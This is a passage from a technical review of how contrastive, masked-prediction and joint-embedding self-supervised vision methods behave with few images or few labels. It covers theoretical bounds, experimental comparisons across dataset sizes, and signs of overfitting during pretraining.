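*How Mask Matters* (2022) connects MAE to contrastive learning, with masking supplying the matching pairs. It proves that a small modified MAE loss implies a small classification error, with a limit that depends on the masking ratio. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) extends the argument to masked pretraining in general. Because the proof treats masked prediction as a kind of view matching, it gives little reason to expect contrastive and generative methods to have opposite data needs.

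*Learning Mask Invariant Mutual Information for Masked Image Modeling* (2025) derives an error term for masked prediction that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves it. Part of Arora and colleagues' $G_M$ shrinks at the same rate. But the constants in these bounds depend on different assumptions and are usually far too large to predict real accuracy, so a smaller error bound for one method doesn't prove that it needs less data.

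### Direct comparisons in simple models

A direct comparison needs both methods to learn from the same kind of data. Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) made one in *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, again with linear encoders. Each item has $d$ measurements, which combine $r$ signal directions with independent noise in every measurement. For the contrastive method, they split the measurements at random into two halves and treated the halves as views. When the noise is strong, the errors in recovering the signal directions satisfy

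$$\text{contrastive error}\lesssim\frac{r^{3/2}\log d}{d}+\sqrt{\frac{dr}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{autoencoder error}\ge c\sqrt{r}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, larger than $d$, and $c$ is a positive constant. The largest possible error is $\sqrt{r}$, so the autoencoder misses a fixed share of the signal however many items it sees. The contrastive error keeps falling with $n$ until only its first term remains, and that term is small when there are many measurements.

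This result concerns an ordinary autoencoder, whose input contains everything it has to reconstruct, so it doesn't prove that generative methods in general stop improving. Ji and colleagues also tried masking the autoencoder's input and found no benefit, but unlike MAE, their version reconstructed each half of the input from that same half.

That difference turns out to be decisive in a similar linear model. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* compares what the two kinds of reconstruction reward when the encoder keeps a single direction $u$:

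$$\text{unmasked: }u^\top S u\qquad\qquad\text{masked: }\rho(1-\rho)\,u^\top(S-\operatorname{diag}S)\,u$$

Here $S$ is the covariance of the data and $\rho$ is the share of measurements hidden. The diagonal of $S$ holds each measurement's variance, including its noise. Masking removes the diagonal because the model can't use a hidden measurement to predict itself, which leaves only the correlations between different measurements. Under some conditions, the masked model then recovers the signal from a number of items proportional to $d$, while the unmasked model fails however large the ratio of items to $d$ is.

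Ji and colleagues' contrastive method succeeds for the same reason, since no measurement appears in both of its views. The advantage comes from relating one part of an item to another, which both contrastive and masked methods can do. Van Assel and colleagues' reconstruction objective also scores the whole item, so it may overstate how badly independent noise affects MAE. But masking would not remove a background that extends over many patches, because the visible parts of the background help to predict the hidden parts.

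The same theory estimates how many items masked prediction needs. For a weak signal, the number is proportional to

$$1+\frac{1}{K}\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}-1\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of different masks per item. At 75% masking, reusing one mask per item requires about 2.7 times as many items as drawing a fresh mask every time, and using ten masks requires about 1.2 times as many. The estimate comes from a method of statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but simulations agree with it. A small BERT model showed the same order, averaging 62.7 points over eight language tasks with one mask per text, 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks. This gives masked prediction a way to get more from a small dataset, though contrastive learning also draws new views on every pass.

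*Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares masked prediction with latent prediction on an artificial language. Each sentence starts as one hidden symbol. Over $L$ levels, each symbol expands into a short group of symbols by one of $m$ equally likely rules, and only the last level is visible. Each level has $v$ possible symbols. Groups that can come from the same parent are synonyms, and a network can discover which groups are synonyms because they occur in the same contexts.

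Each unresolved rule between a group and the prediction target weakens their statistical link, so the network needs about $m$ times as many samples to detect it. When the target is a visible symbol, the distance grows with every level the network learns. When the target is the network's own representation, it rises along with the features, and the distance stays the same. The samples needed are roughly

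$$\text{masked prediction: }v\,m^{L+1}\qquad\qquad\text{latent prediction: }v\,m^{3}$$

With 16 symbols, 8 rules and 4 levels, these come to about 524,000 and 8,200, ignoring constants. Korchinski and colleagues proved the second figure for a clustering algorithm. They then trained data2vec, a latent-prediction method with a slow-moving teacher, and masked-prediction networks of the same size. Both methods followed the predicted growth with $m$.

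In this language, the generative method needs far more data, contrary to the common claim. The model may also explain why masked prediction can still appear to need little. Learning the lowest level of features takes only about $vm^3$ samples with either target, and the higher levels become learnable in turn as the data grows. Kong and Zhang's results fit this pattern, since MAE needed far fewer pre-training images to do well after fine-tuning than on a linear probe. But the artificial language has a fixed structure and no irrelevant noise, and latent prediction is not contrastive learning.

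None of these results predicts that contrastive methods need more data while generative methods saturate early. Van Assel and colleagues' thresholds come closest, because they favour reconstruction when irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which alterations would suit the data. Someone with a small collection of unusual images may well be in that position. They would need to know what to alter, and more images of the same kind would not lower the threshold.

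## Which objective does better when images or labels are scarce?

A method that works well when images are scarce may not work well when only labels are scarce. A hospital with only a few thousand scans has little data for pretraining. If it has a million scans, of which doctors have labelled a few hundred, pretraining may go well, but adapting the encoder afterwards is difficult.

Most methods were developed on ImageNet or larger collections. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) argue in *Escaping the big data paradigm in self-supervised representation learning* that this reliance on scale excludes both researchers with small budgets and fields where images are hard to collect.

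### Shrinking ImageNet while keeping the number of updates fixed

Most later work refers to an early result from El-Nouby and colleagues. They pretrained a small ViT on 1%, 10% and 100% of ImageNet, with about 375,000 updates each time. They then fine-tuned each model on iNaturalist 2019, which has 265,240 labelled photographs in 1,010 classes. Without pretraining, the network reached 67.5% accuracy.

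| Pretraining images | BEiT | SplitMask | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of ImageNet (12,800) | 74.1% | 74.8% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
| 10% of ImageNet (128,000) | 74.5% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 75.0% |
| All of ImageNet (1,280,000) | 75.2% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 75.8% |
| COCO (118,000) | 74.4% | 76.3% | 71.9% | – |

BEiT, which uses masked prediction, gained almost as much from pretraining on 12,800 images as on a hundred times as many. DINO gained only 2.6 points over no pretraining with the smallest set but 10.9 with the largest. BEiT led by 4.0 points with 1% of the full dataset and by 1.4 with 10%, while DINO led by 3.2 with all of it. A straight line between the last two results, with dataset size on a logarithmic scale, suggests that DINO overtakes BEiT at about 260,000 images, but this is a rough guess because there are only three dataset sizes.

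El-Nouby and colleagues' SplitMask, a variant of BEiT, did best with 5% of ImageNet, or 64,000 images. Pretraining on even 1,000 images, one from each class, gave about four points more than no pretraining.

Qi and colleagues later reported the same ordering for 3D shapes. But iNaturalist 2019 has twenty times as many labelled images as the smallest pretraining set. The network could learn a lot about species during fine-tuning, so it needed only a good starting point from pretraining. Kong and Zhang found that MAE can provide one with very few images, long before its features separate classes without fine-tuning.

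The last row of the table shows the effect of image type, because COCO is about as large as the 10% subset. COCO photographs show everyday scenes with many objects, whereas most ImageNet photographs show one main object. DINO scored 1.2 points lower after pretraining on COCO than on the 10% subset, while BEiT's score hardly changed and SplitMask's improved. El-Nouby and colleagues suggest that DINO depends on images with one central object. DINO learns to give similar representations to two crops of the same image. Two crops of a dog photograph usually both show the dog, but two crops of a street scene may show a bicycle and a shop window.

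Results were similar for object detection on COCO. With a base-size ViT, BEiT scored 46.7 after pretraining on COCO alone and 46.3 after pretraining on ImageNet. DINO scored 43.1 after pretraining on COCO, about the same as a network without pretraining that was trained on detection for twice as long (43.0). El-Nouby and colleagues give no detection score for DINO pretrained on ImageNet, so DINO might be weak at this task regardless of which images it is pretrained on.

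### Did BEiT and SplitMask have outside help?

The network that supplies BEiT's visual tokens, called the tokenizer, usually comes from the image generator DALL-E and was trained on a large outside dataset. A BEiT model pretrained on 12,800 images could therefore have benefited indirectly from the many more images used to train its tokenizer.

DALL-E's training data can't explain BEiT's lead, because El-Nouby and colleagues did the small-data runs with a tokenizer that needs no training. They drew 8,192 random vectors and labelled each patch with the number of the vector it most resembled. On the full ImageNet, BEiT scored 75.2% with both this tokenizer and DALL-E's.

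SplitMask complicates the comparison in another way because it includes a contrastive loss. It divides an image's patches into two halves, encodes each half separately and predicts the tokens of one from the other. It also averages the decoder's output for each half into a single vector and uses InfoNCE to match the two vectors.

The method that did best on 12,800 images was therefore partly contrastive. It beat BEiT by 0.7 points, but it also has a different decoder and learns from every patch, so the contrastive loss may not explain the gain. InfoNCE at least did no visible harm on a small dataset when combined with masked prediction. The experiment is good evidence that masked prediction beats DINO on few images after fine-tuning, but it included no purely contrastive method, so it is weak evidence about SimCLR or MoCo.

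### Pretraining on nothing but the target images

If masked prediction needs so few images, it might not need ImageNet. El-Nouby and colleagues tested this by pretraining on each target task's training images, then fine-tuning on the same images with their labels. The table shows the small ViT's accuracy.

| Target dataset | Training images | No pretraining | SplitMask on target images | BEiT on ImageNet | Supervised on ImageNet |
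|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 8,144 | 35.3% | 92.8% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| Clipart | 34,019 | 41.0% | 78.3% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Sketch | 49,115 | 37.2% | 70.7% | 68.5% | 72.5% |
| Painting | 52,867 | 38.4% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 74.2% |
| Food101 | 75,750 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% |

On Stanford Cars, pre-training raised the network's accuracy from 35.3% to 92.8% without any extra images. Part of that gap may exist because the network trained from scratch wasn't trained for long enough, since longer training considerably helped networks without pre-training in the detection test. The comparison with ImageNet is more informative, because SplitMask pre-trained on 8,144 car photographs matched BEiT pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million general photographs.

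The advantage did not hold for every network or every kind of image. With the larger ViT-Base, BEiT pretrained on ImageNet scored 93.9% on Cars, against 93.1% for SplitMask pretrained on Cars. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet remained best for clipart, sketches and paintings. BEiT, unlike SplitMask, also became unstable during long pretraining on clipart and sketches.

### Five methods on 1,000 to 100,000 images

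In June 2026, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology each studied smaller datasets with a different method. All used a ViT-Tiny, with under six million parameters, and Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. Each student drew subsets of 1,000 to 100,000 images, with every smaller subset contained in the larger ones.

*Reducing Data for Vision Foundation Models* (Kuleshov, 2026) studied MoCo v3, the only one of the five methods that uses InfoNCE. A thesis with the same title (Margulis, 2026) studied DINO. *How Does the Downstream Accuracy of Barlow Twins Scale with Pre-training Set Size?* (Olerinskiy, 2026) studied Barlow Twins, a joint-embedding method without negatives. It makes each output number agree across two views and keeps the different output numbers uncorrelated, which prevents collapse. *Reducing data in visual AI* (Terziev,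 2026) studied MAE, and *Reducing Data in Visual AI* (Plotnikov, 2026) studied I-JEPA.

All the scores below come from linear probes on frozen encoders. VTAB-1k is an average over 19 classification tasks with 1,000 labelled images each.

| Method | Length of pretraining | Test | Untrained | 1,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | Until progress stopped | VTAB-1k | 21.4% | 33.3% | about 42% |
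| Barlow Twins | 1,000 epochs | VTAB-1k | 24.4% | 33.7% | 39.2% |
| DINO | 200 epochs | VTAB-1k | 24.4% | 24.1% | 42.5% |
| DINO | 200 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 41.1% | 79.1% |
| MAE | Until progress stopped, or 100,000 updates | CIFAR-10 | – | 59.6% | 69.5% |
| I-JEPA | 300 epochs | CIFAR-10 | 37.5% | 32.9% | 62.5% |

The last MoCo score is an estimate from Kuleshov's average gain of 1.33 points per doubling of the data.

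MoCo's result at 1,000 images is the most important one for the common claim. Training on those images improved this purely contrastive method by nearly 12 points over an untrained network, so contrastive learning can learn useful features from very little data. Accuracy then rose steadily with the logarithm of the dataset size, with no sign of a minimum size below which the method failed.

Here too, MAE does better with fewer images and DINO with more. With 16,000 images, MAE scored 67.0% on CIFAR-10 and DINO 52.2%, but with 100,000 images DINO led by almost ten points. In El-Nouby and colleagues' experiment, masked prediction still led at 128,000 images. The lead changing at a larger number of images there is consistent with the difference between the tests, because fine-tuning favours masked models and linear probes favour DINO.

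Plotnikov also compared all five methods on CIFAR-10. I-JEPA came last at every dataset size, and with 1,000 images it did worse than an untrained network. Plotnikov treats the ranking as only indicative because nobody tuned the other methods exhaustively. The ranking also doesn't fully agree with Margulis's results, in which DINO's 52.2% at 16,000 images is below I-JEPA's 58.8%.

The probes add further uncertainty, so small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better. Kuleshov and Olerinskiy both tested an untrained ViT-Tiny on VTAB-1k and got scores three points apart. For CIFAR-10, Margulis used the summary token, while Terziev averaged the patch features, normalised them and trained the classifier for ten times as many epochs.

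More images also helped some tasks much more than others. As the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 Tiny ImageNet images, Barlow Twins gained 10.4 points on VTAB's natural photographs, 3.3 on medical and satellite images, and 2.4 on tasks such as counting objects and judging distances. Kuleshov found the same order with MoCo. Tiny ImageNet consists of natural photographs, so adding more of them seems to help little with tasks that look very different.

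### How training length changes the ranking

DINO appeared to learn nothing from 1,000 images, but it had very little training. At a batch size of 256, 200 epochs of 1,000 images is fewer than 800 updates. Kuleshov trained MoCo on the same number of images for 4,865 epochs with a batch size of 125, or about 39,000 updates. DINO's failure may therefore be due to the short schedule rather than the objective. Margulis suggests that training on so few distinct images can't move the network away from its random start, but the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

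Margulis did vary the training length at 32,000 images, and the effect was large:

| Unique images | Epochs | Samples seen | DINO, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 200 | 6.4 million | 62.5% |
| 32,000 | 600 | 19.2 million | 73.2% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 20 million | 79.1% |

Going from 32,000 to 100,000 images adds 5.9 points when the number of samples seen during training is nearly equal. When both runs last 200 epochs, the gain is 16.7 points, but almost two thirds of that comes from more training rather than more data.

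The number of small crops also mattered. DINO normally adds six to its two large ones. After 200 epochs on 32,000 images, leaving them out raised accuracy from 62.5% to 70.1%. MAE scores between 67.0% and 69.5% at that size, so removing the small crops was enough to move DINO from below MAE to above it. After 600 epochs, DINO without small crops was still one point ahead of DINO with them.

It might seem that giving every dataset size the same number of updates would solve the problem, as El-Nouby and colleagues did. Plotnikov tried this with I-JEPA and made the small-data results worse:

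| Unique images | Predictor | 300 epochs | Updates matched to 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 6 layers | 61.5% | 56.6% |
| 32,000 | 1 layer | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| 16,000 | 1 layer | 58.8% | 52.5% |

The extra updates steadily lowered accuracy. When small and large datasets get the same number of epochs, the model trained on the small one can be undertrained, but matching the number of updates instead can train it past its peak accuracy. If DINO peaks early on small datasets, as I-JEPA did, then an earlier checkpoint may have been more accurate than the one trained for 30,000 epochs on 1% of ImageNet. Settings tuned for the full dataset could also have lowered DINO's accuracy, as Moutakanni and colleagues found with DINOv2.

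The choice of checkpoint can make accuracy seem to plateau as the dataset grows. When Plotnikov used the final checkpoint, I-JEPA with a one-layer predictor did worse with 100,000 images than with 64,000. But across four runs at 100,000 images, average accuracy peaked at 65.0% at epoch 100, above the 64.1% from the smaller dataset, and fell to 61.2% by epoch 300. MAE's curve may instead flatten because training stopped too early. Terziev's runs with more than 16,000 images were still improving when they reached the limit of 100,000 updates.

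Keeping the best checkpoint is fairer than fixing epochs or updates, but researchers need a way to identify it. Olerinskiy chose checkpoints by a nearest-neighbour test on Tiny ImageNet. Using each VTAB task's own validation images instead would have added almost nothing at 1,000 images and about 1.5 points at 64,000 or more. A similar rule for I-JEPA lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. A difference of a few points between two methods may therefore depend on which checkpoint each researcher kept.

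### Settings that suit a small dataset

Kuleshov found that the best batch size for MoCo was smaller for smaller datasets, although contrastive methods have a reputation for needing very large batches. Each score in the comparison is linear-probe accuracy on Tiny ImageNet itself, from a single run.

| Unique images | Batch of 125 | Batch of 250 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
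| 1,000 | 10.2% | 10.1% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 19.7% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| 16,000 | 29.1% | 31.9% | 32.7% | 30.7% |
| 64,000 | – | 39.4% | 42.8% | 43.4% |

Kuleshov suggests that small batches make the updates noisier, which can limit overfitting, and that large batches contrast each image with nearly the same negatives every time. The use of images from the same class as each other's negatives can't explain the trend, because every subset has the same 200 classes in equal numbers. Someone with 4,000 images can use a small batch without losing accuracy, and may gain some.

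For MAE, the corresponding setting is the masking ratio. Terziev found that masking 62.5% of the patches worked better than the usual 75% on small subsets, by about 1.3 points at 4,000 images. The two ratios were equal at 16,000 images, and 75% was better at 64,000. The suggested reason is that masking less makes the task easier, which lets the model learn more from each image.

By contrast, El-Nouby and colleagues raised the share of hidden patches from 50% to 75% for their smallest datasets and added stronger augmentation to delay overfitting. The two findings may be compatible, because 75% masking leaves only 16 visible patches in Terziev's 64-patch images but 49 in El-Nouby and colleagues' larger ones. Predicting the hidden patches could be too hard with 16 visible but not with 49. The studies also differ in how they choose which patches to hide and in whether they fine-tune, so neither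 supports a general rule for small datasets.

Changing the network's design can improve accuracy more than adding images. For I-JEPA trained on 32,000 images, using a one-layer predictor and doubling the encoder's width raised accuracy from 61.5% to 68.8%. With the original design, increasing the dataset from 16,000 to 100,000 images added only 3.7 points. Plotnikov suspects that a deep predictor solves the pretraining task by itself and leaves the encoder with less to learn, though the supporting measurements were inconclusive. With only 1,000 or 2,000 images, the one-layer predictor did worse than the deeper one.

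### Why the ranking changes at around 100,000 images

*Self-supervised visual learning in the low-data regime* (Konstantakos, Cani and colleagues, 2024) compared methods on datasets of roughly 50,000 to 300,000 images. Each method trained its customary network: SimCLR a ResNet-50, which is convolutional, and DINO and MAE a ViT-Large, which has more than ten times as many parameters. Differences between SimCLR and the other two may therefore be partly due to the network, but DINO and MAE can be compared more directly.

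In the first three rows below, an answer is correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses; in the others, the first guess must be right. For the first five rows, all three methods learned from ImageNet-100 or, for the scenes, from 35,000 photographs of places. For the last three, they learned from images of the same general kind as the test images.

| Test | SimCLR (ResNet-50) | DINO (ViT-Large) | MAE (ViT-Large) |
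|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 73.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% |
| COCO | 70.8% | 75.7% | 74.4% |
| Scenes (SUN) | 51.7% | 55.2% | 53.3% |
| VTAB, natural photographs | 62.5% | 65.2% | 66.7% |
| VTAB, structured tasks | 60.1% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Chest X-rays | 68.2% | 76.4% | 72.1% |
| Luggage X-rays | 73.3% | 74.1% | 69.7% |
| Blood cells | 62.4% | 80.5% | 78.2% |

SimCLR did best when the test images came from the pretraining dataset, DINO did best on most other tests, and MAE did best on VTAB. Konstantakos and colleagues infer from the VTAB result that MAE needs less pretraining data than DINO to learn general features. Fine-tuning could also explain the result, because masked models usually compare better with other methods when fine-tuned than when tested with linear probes. The researchers used linear probes by default, but say they followed VTAB's own procedure for this test, which normally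 fine-tunes the whole network.

With 100,000 to 130,000 images, the studies disagree mostly because they tested the encoders differently. DINO beat MAE with a frozen encoder in the Delft work and on most of Konstantakos and colleagues' tests, while masked prediction beat DINO after fine-tuning in El-Nouby and colleagues' work.

Results agree less below that scale. In a senior thesis at Brown University, Ghandikota reports that MAE scored 5 to 10 points below joint-embedding methods on linear probes, from the full ImageNet down to Imagenette, a ten-class subset with about 9,500 training images. But Terziev's MAE did much better than Margulis's DINO at a similar dataset size, probably because DINO's 200-epoch schedule gave it few updates on the small subsets.

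Konstantakos and colleagues also looked for the smallest dataset on which SimCLR is worthwhile. They reduced ImageNet-100 in steps and compared a linear classifier on SimCLR's frozen features with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the labels:

| Images | SimCLR, frozen | From scratch with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 73.5% | 70.6% |
| 80,000 | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| 65,000 | 67.7% | 67.4% |
| 50,000 | 63.9% | 64.8% |

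Their conclusion that self-supervised learning becomes ineffective somewhere between 50,000 and 65,000 images is too broad. Training from scratch adjusted every weight to the labels, while SimCLR's encoder stayed fixed. The table therefore shows when frozen features beat full supervised training with the same images and labels, not when the network stops learning anything from pretraining. Kuleshov compared frozen pretrained features with frozen untrained ones and found a clear benefit from pretraining at 1,000 images.

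Their own medical results also conflict with such a limit. DINO pretrained on 32,000 medical images scored 76.4% on chest X-rays, compared with 74.5% for supervised pretraining on all of ImageNet and 74.8% for DINOv2, which was pretrained on 142 million images. DINOv2 did better on satellite photographs and blood cells, so closely related images don't always make up for having fewer of them.

The absolute scores suggest that some of these networks were undertrained. Robinson and colleagues' contrastive encoder reached 80.4% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, while Konstantakos and colleagues' SimCLR reached 73.5% top-5 accuracy. Konstantakos and colleagues stopped training according to the validation loss, which is an unreliable guide to the quality of contrastive features. A very large masked model can also overfit a dataset of this size. Their rankings may reflect how well each method suited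 this setup as much as how much data it needs.

### Few labels: frozen or fine-tuned?

When labels are scarce, freezing the encoder should reduce the risk of overfitting because far fewer weights have to be learned. For a ten-class task, a linear classifier on a ViT-Tiny has fewer than 2,000 weights, while fine-tuning adjusts more than five million. But a frozen encoder's features can't adapt to the task, and masked models are weakest when their features are used unchanged.

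Konstantakos and colleagues tested frozen encoders with 5% and 10% of the labels, after pretraining on all the images in each dataset:

| Dataset | Labels per class | SimCLR | DINO | MAE | ViT-Large from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | 1,000 | 73.5% | 72.1% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 66.4% | 70.6% | 67.8% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 59.7% | 63.2% | 61.3% | 64.7% |
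| Places-100 | 350 | 69.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| Places-100 | 35 | 58.3% | 62.6% | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Places-100 | about 18 | 55.2% | 59.3% | 57.0% | 61.3% |

With all the labels, DINO, MAE and SimCLR score within 1.4 points of one another, and DINO is last. With fewer labels, DINO ranks first on both datasets. On ImageNet-100, removing 90% of the labels lowered DINO's score by 1.5 points, MAE's by 4.9 and SimCLR's by 7.1. A likely reason is that DINO's features already group images by class, so a few labeled examples are enough to place the boundaries between classes. MAE used the same network and images as DINO, which suggests that the objective caused its larger drop. SimCLR's drop could also come from its smaller network.

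The from-scratch scores are hard to believe. They beat the pretrained scores in most few-label cases, which would be a strong argument against pretraining if they were right. On ImageNet-100, a ViT-Large with no pretraining lost only 1.4 points when 90% of its labels were removed. In Kong and Zhang's experiments, a ViT without pretraining lost 46 points after the same cut on the full ImageNet. The datasets and scoring differ, but those differences wouldn't be expected to produce such a large gap. The comparison between DINO and MAE is more trustworthy than the comparison of either with the from-scratch baseline.

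Fine-tuning a masked model can be worthwhile even with fairly few labels. Kong and Zhang's MAE, pretrained on all of ImageNet, did better when they fine-tuned it with 10% of the labels, about 128 per class, than when they froze its encoder and used all the labels.

The same seems to hold when unlabelled images are also scarce. After pretraining on 1,000 images and fine-tuning on 10% of the labels, MAE beat MoCo v3 by nearly 12 points, although MoCo v3's frozen features were much better than MAE's. But MoCo v3's pretraining was short in that experiment, and Kuleshov's results suggest that MoCo v3 needs thousands of epochs on so few images.

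Fine-tuning doesn't always reverse the order. *Self-Supervised to JEPA*, a collection of pretrained ViT-Tiny models, includes results on CIFAR-10 for both kinds of test:

| Method | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 72.9% | 86.8% |
| BYOL | 73.8% | 86.2% |
| MoCo | 69.7% | 85.0% |
| I-JEPA | 56.3% | 83.3% |
| MAE | 49.1% | 83.6% |
| Supervised, from scratch | – | 78.7% |

SimCLR's lead over MAE shrank from 24 points to 3. These scores suggest that joint-embedding methods are the lower-risk choice for a small network if the encoder has to stay frozen, and that the choice matters much less if the encoder can be fine-tuned. They don't show how the gap depends on the number of labels.

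A compromise is to fine-tune only part of the encoder, which leaves far fewer weights to fit. When Kaiming He and colleagues tuned just the last of MAE's 24 blocks, they got about two thirds of the gain from tuning all of them. Their test used all of ImageNet's labels, though, and the benefit could be smaller with a few dozen labels per class.

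## When does pretraining overfit, and how can one tell?

Masked prediction overfits when a large network makes enough passes over few images, though overfitting is commonly described as a problem of contrastive methods. The best evidence comes from *On Data Scaling in Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The study used SimMIM to pretrain SwinV2 networks with between 49 million and 1 billion parameters. SwinV2 is a kind of Vision Transformer that compares patches within local windows. The datasets ranged from 10% of ImageNet (128,000 images) to ImageNet-22K (14.2 million images in about 22,000 classes).

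Training lasted 125,000, 250,000 or 500,000 updates for every dataset, with 2,048 images per update. The longest runs therefore processed about a billion samples, which is 72 passes over ImageNet-22K, 800 over ImageNet and 8,000 over the 10% subset.

### Large masked models on few images

The table gives each network's accuracy after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, using whichever training length worked best.

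| Network | Parameters | 10% of ImageNet | 20% | 50% | 100% | ImageNet-22K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-S | 49 million | 83.2% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% | – |
| SwinV2-B | 87 million | 83.6% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| SwinV2-L | 195 million | 83.7% | 84.7% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 85.8% |
| SwinV2-H | 655 million | – | 84.4% | 85.7% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| SwinV2-g | 1,061 million | – | – | 85.8% | 86.5% | 86.5% |

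With 20% of ImageNet, SwinV2-H did slightly worse than SwinV2-L, which has less than a third as many parameters. With all of ImageNet, it did better. The effect of overfitting is clearer on ADE20K, a test in which a network labels every pixel of a scene. These are SwinV2-L's scores, again measured as average overlap out of 100:

| Pretraining images | 125,000 updates | 250,000 updates | 500,000 updates |
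|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of ImageNet | 43.4 | 43.1 | 41.9 |
| 20% of ImageNet | 46.4 | 47.3 | 45.6 |
| 50% of ImageNet | 48.0 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| 100% of ImageNet | 48.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet-22K | 47.4 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

On both of the smaller subsets, the score was lower after 4,000 epochs than after 2,000. On half of ImageNet, it was still rising after 1,600 epochs. El-Nouby and colleagues found that transfer performance leveled off at a similar point, around 3,000 epochs. SwinV2-S, the smallest network, scored about 43.5 on the 10% subset however long it trained, so it ended with a higher score than SwinV2-L.

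The reconstructions also suggest memorisation. In one training photograph, the visible parts of a dog were white, yet SwinV2-L pretrained on 10% of ImageNet correctly filled in black hair. The same network pretrained on all of ImageNet predicted white hair. The network pretrained on 10% reconstructed new photographs less well than the one pretrained on the full dataset.

The number of images mattered more here than the number of classes. SwinV2-L reached 83.5% after pretraining on 128,000 images from all 1,000 classes and 83.4% with 127,000 images from only 100 classes.

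El-Nouby and colleagues found that BEiT gained little from more images. Xie and colleagues argue that earlier work overlooked training length, but El-Nouby and colleagues gave every subset about 375,000 updates, so the size of their network seems a better explanation for the small gain. In the first table, going from 10% to 100% of ImageNet added 0.9 points for SwinV2-S and 2.2 for the larger SwinV2-L.

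Pretraining on ImageNet-22K, which has eleven times as many images as ImageNet, barely improved any of the networks, possibly because none of them overfitted the full ImageNet and so there was no memorisation for the extra images to prevent. Xie and colleagues suspect that networks with more than a billion parameters would overfit the full ImageNet.

An even larger network might also recover from overfitting. In supervised learning, test error sometimes shows double descent: it falls as networks grow, rises around the size where they can just barely fit the training data, and then falls again. SwinV2-H's lower score on 20% of ImageNet could be the rising part of such a curve, but Xie and colleagues did not train a larger network on that subset. For joint-embedding methods without negatives, *On Different Faces of Model Scaling in Supervised and Self-Supervised Learning* reports no observable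 double descent at commonly used network sizes. That result doesn't cover masked prediction or InfoNCE, and because it concerns network size, it doesn't rule out a decline from training too long.

### Why validation loss tracked transfer

Xie and colleagues measured the pretraining loss on ImageNet's validation images and compared it with fine-tuned performance on five tasks. Lower validation loss correlated with better performance on all five, both for models that had overfitted and for those that had not. The correlations were strongest on ADE20K (−0.91 and −0.90) and weakest on iNaturalist 2018 (−0.54 and −0.78).

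Training loss was a poor guide to performance. On ADE20K, the correlation between the two was −0.14 among models that had not overfitted and +0.75 among those that had, so overfitted models with lower training loss tended to perform worse.

Validation loss probably predicted transfer accuracy because every run used the same masks and pixel targets, which put the losses on one scale. Memorising training images doesn't help a network fill in new ones, so it can lower its validation loss only by learning relations that hold across photographs, which later tasks can also use. Part of the correlation may reflect network size, since larger networks had both lower validation losses and better transfer when they did not overfit. The slope of accuracy against loss also differed between the two groups, so a given loss does not correspond to a fixed accuracy.

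A change of mask breaks the comparison. He and colleagues' regular grid of visible patches, for example, gave a lower loss than random masks but worse features. A change of decoder can break it too, as Xie and colleagues found with SwinV2-B on 20% of ImageNet:

| Decoder | Training loss | Validation loss | Fine-tuned accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear layer | 0.46 | 0.47 | 84.4% |
| 4 blocks | 0.44 | 0.48 | 84.4% |
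| 8 blocks | 0.41 | 0.50 | 84.5% |

The larger decoders overfitted more, but this did not make the encoder worse. Xie and colleagues speculate that the decoder protects the encoder from the effects of overfitting. MAE also has a separate decoder, so its validation loss may rise without the encoder getting worse.

### Contrastive and joint-embedding losses

The InfoNCE loss predicts downstream accuracy much less reliably when the augmentation varies. In *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025), changing the augmentation raised linear-probe accuracy from 40% to 80%, while the loss mostly stayed between 4.8 and 5.0. The augmentation determines which features the encoder can use to match the views, and very different features, including shortcuts, can match them about equally well.

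When the augmentation is fixed, a rising validation loss is a sign of memorisation. When Rabin and colleagues overtrained SimCLR, the part of this loss that covers matching views began to rise before the total did, so plotting that part separately gives an earlier warning.

*On the Generalization and Causal Explanation in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that in SimCLR, BYOL and three other joint-embedding methods, the test accuracy of last-layer features rose, fell and then settled during pretraining, while the accuracy of early-layer features rose and stayed high. Someone who suspects overfitting could therefore test features from an earlier layer before discarding the network.

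Some joint-embedding losses are better guides to downstream accuracy than InfoNCE. *LeJEPA* (2025) describes a method that pulls views together and prevents collapse by pushing the outputs towards a normal distribution. Across runs with different settings, the rank correlation between its training loss and linear-probe accuracy was about 0.85 in magnitude, and nearly 0.99 after the loss was rescaled. The loss is therefore useful for choosing between runs, but it may not reveal a decline in accuracy within one run.

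### Effective rank and other label-free signals

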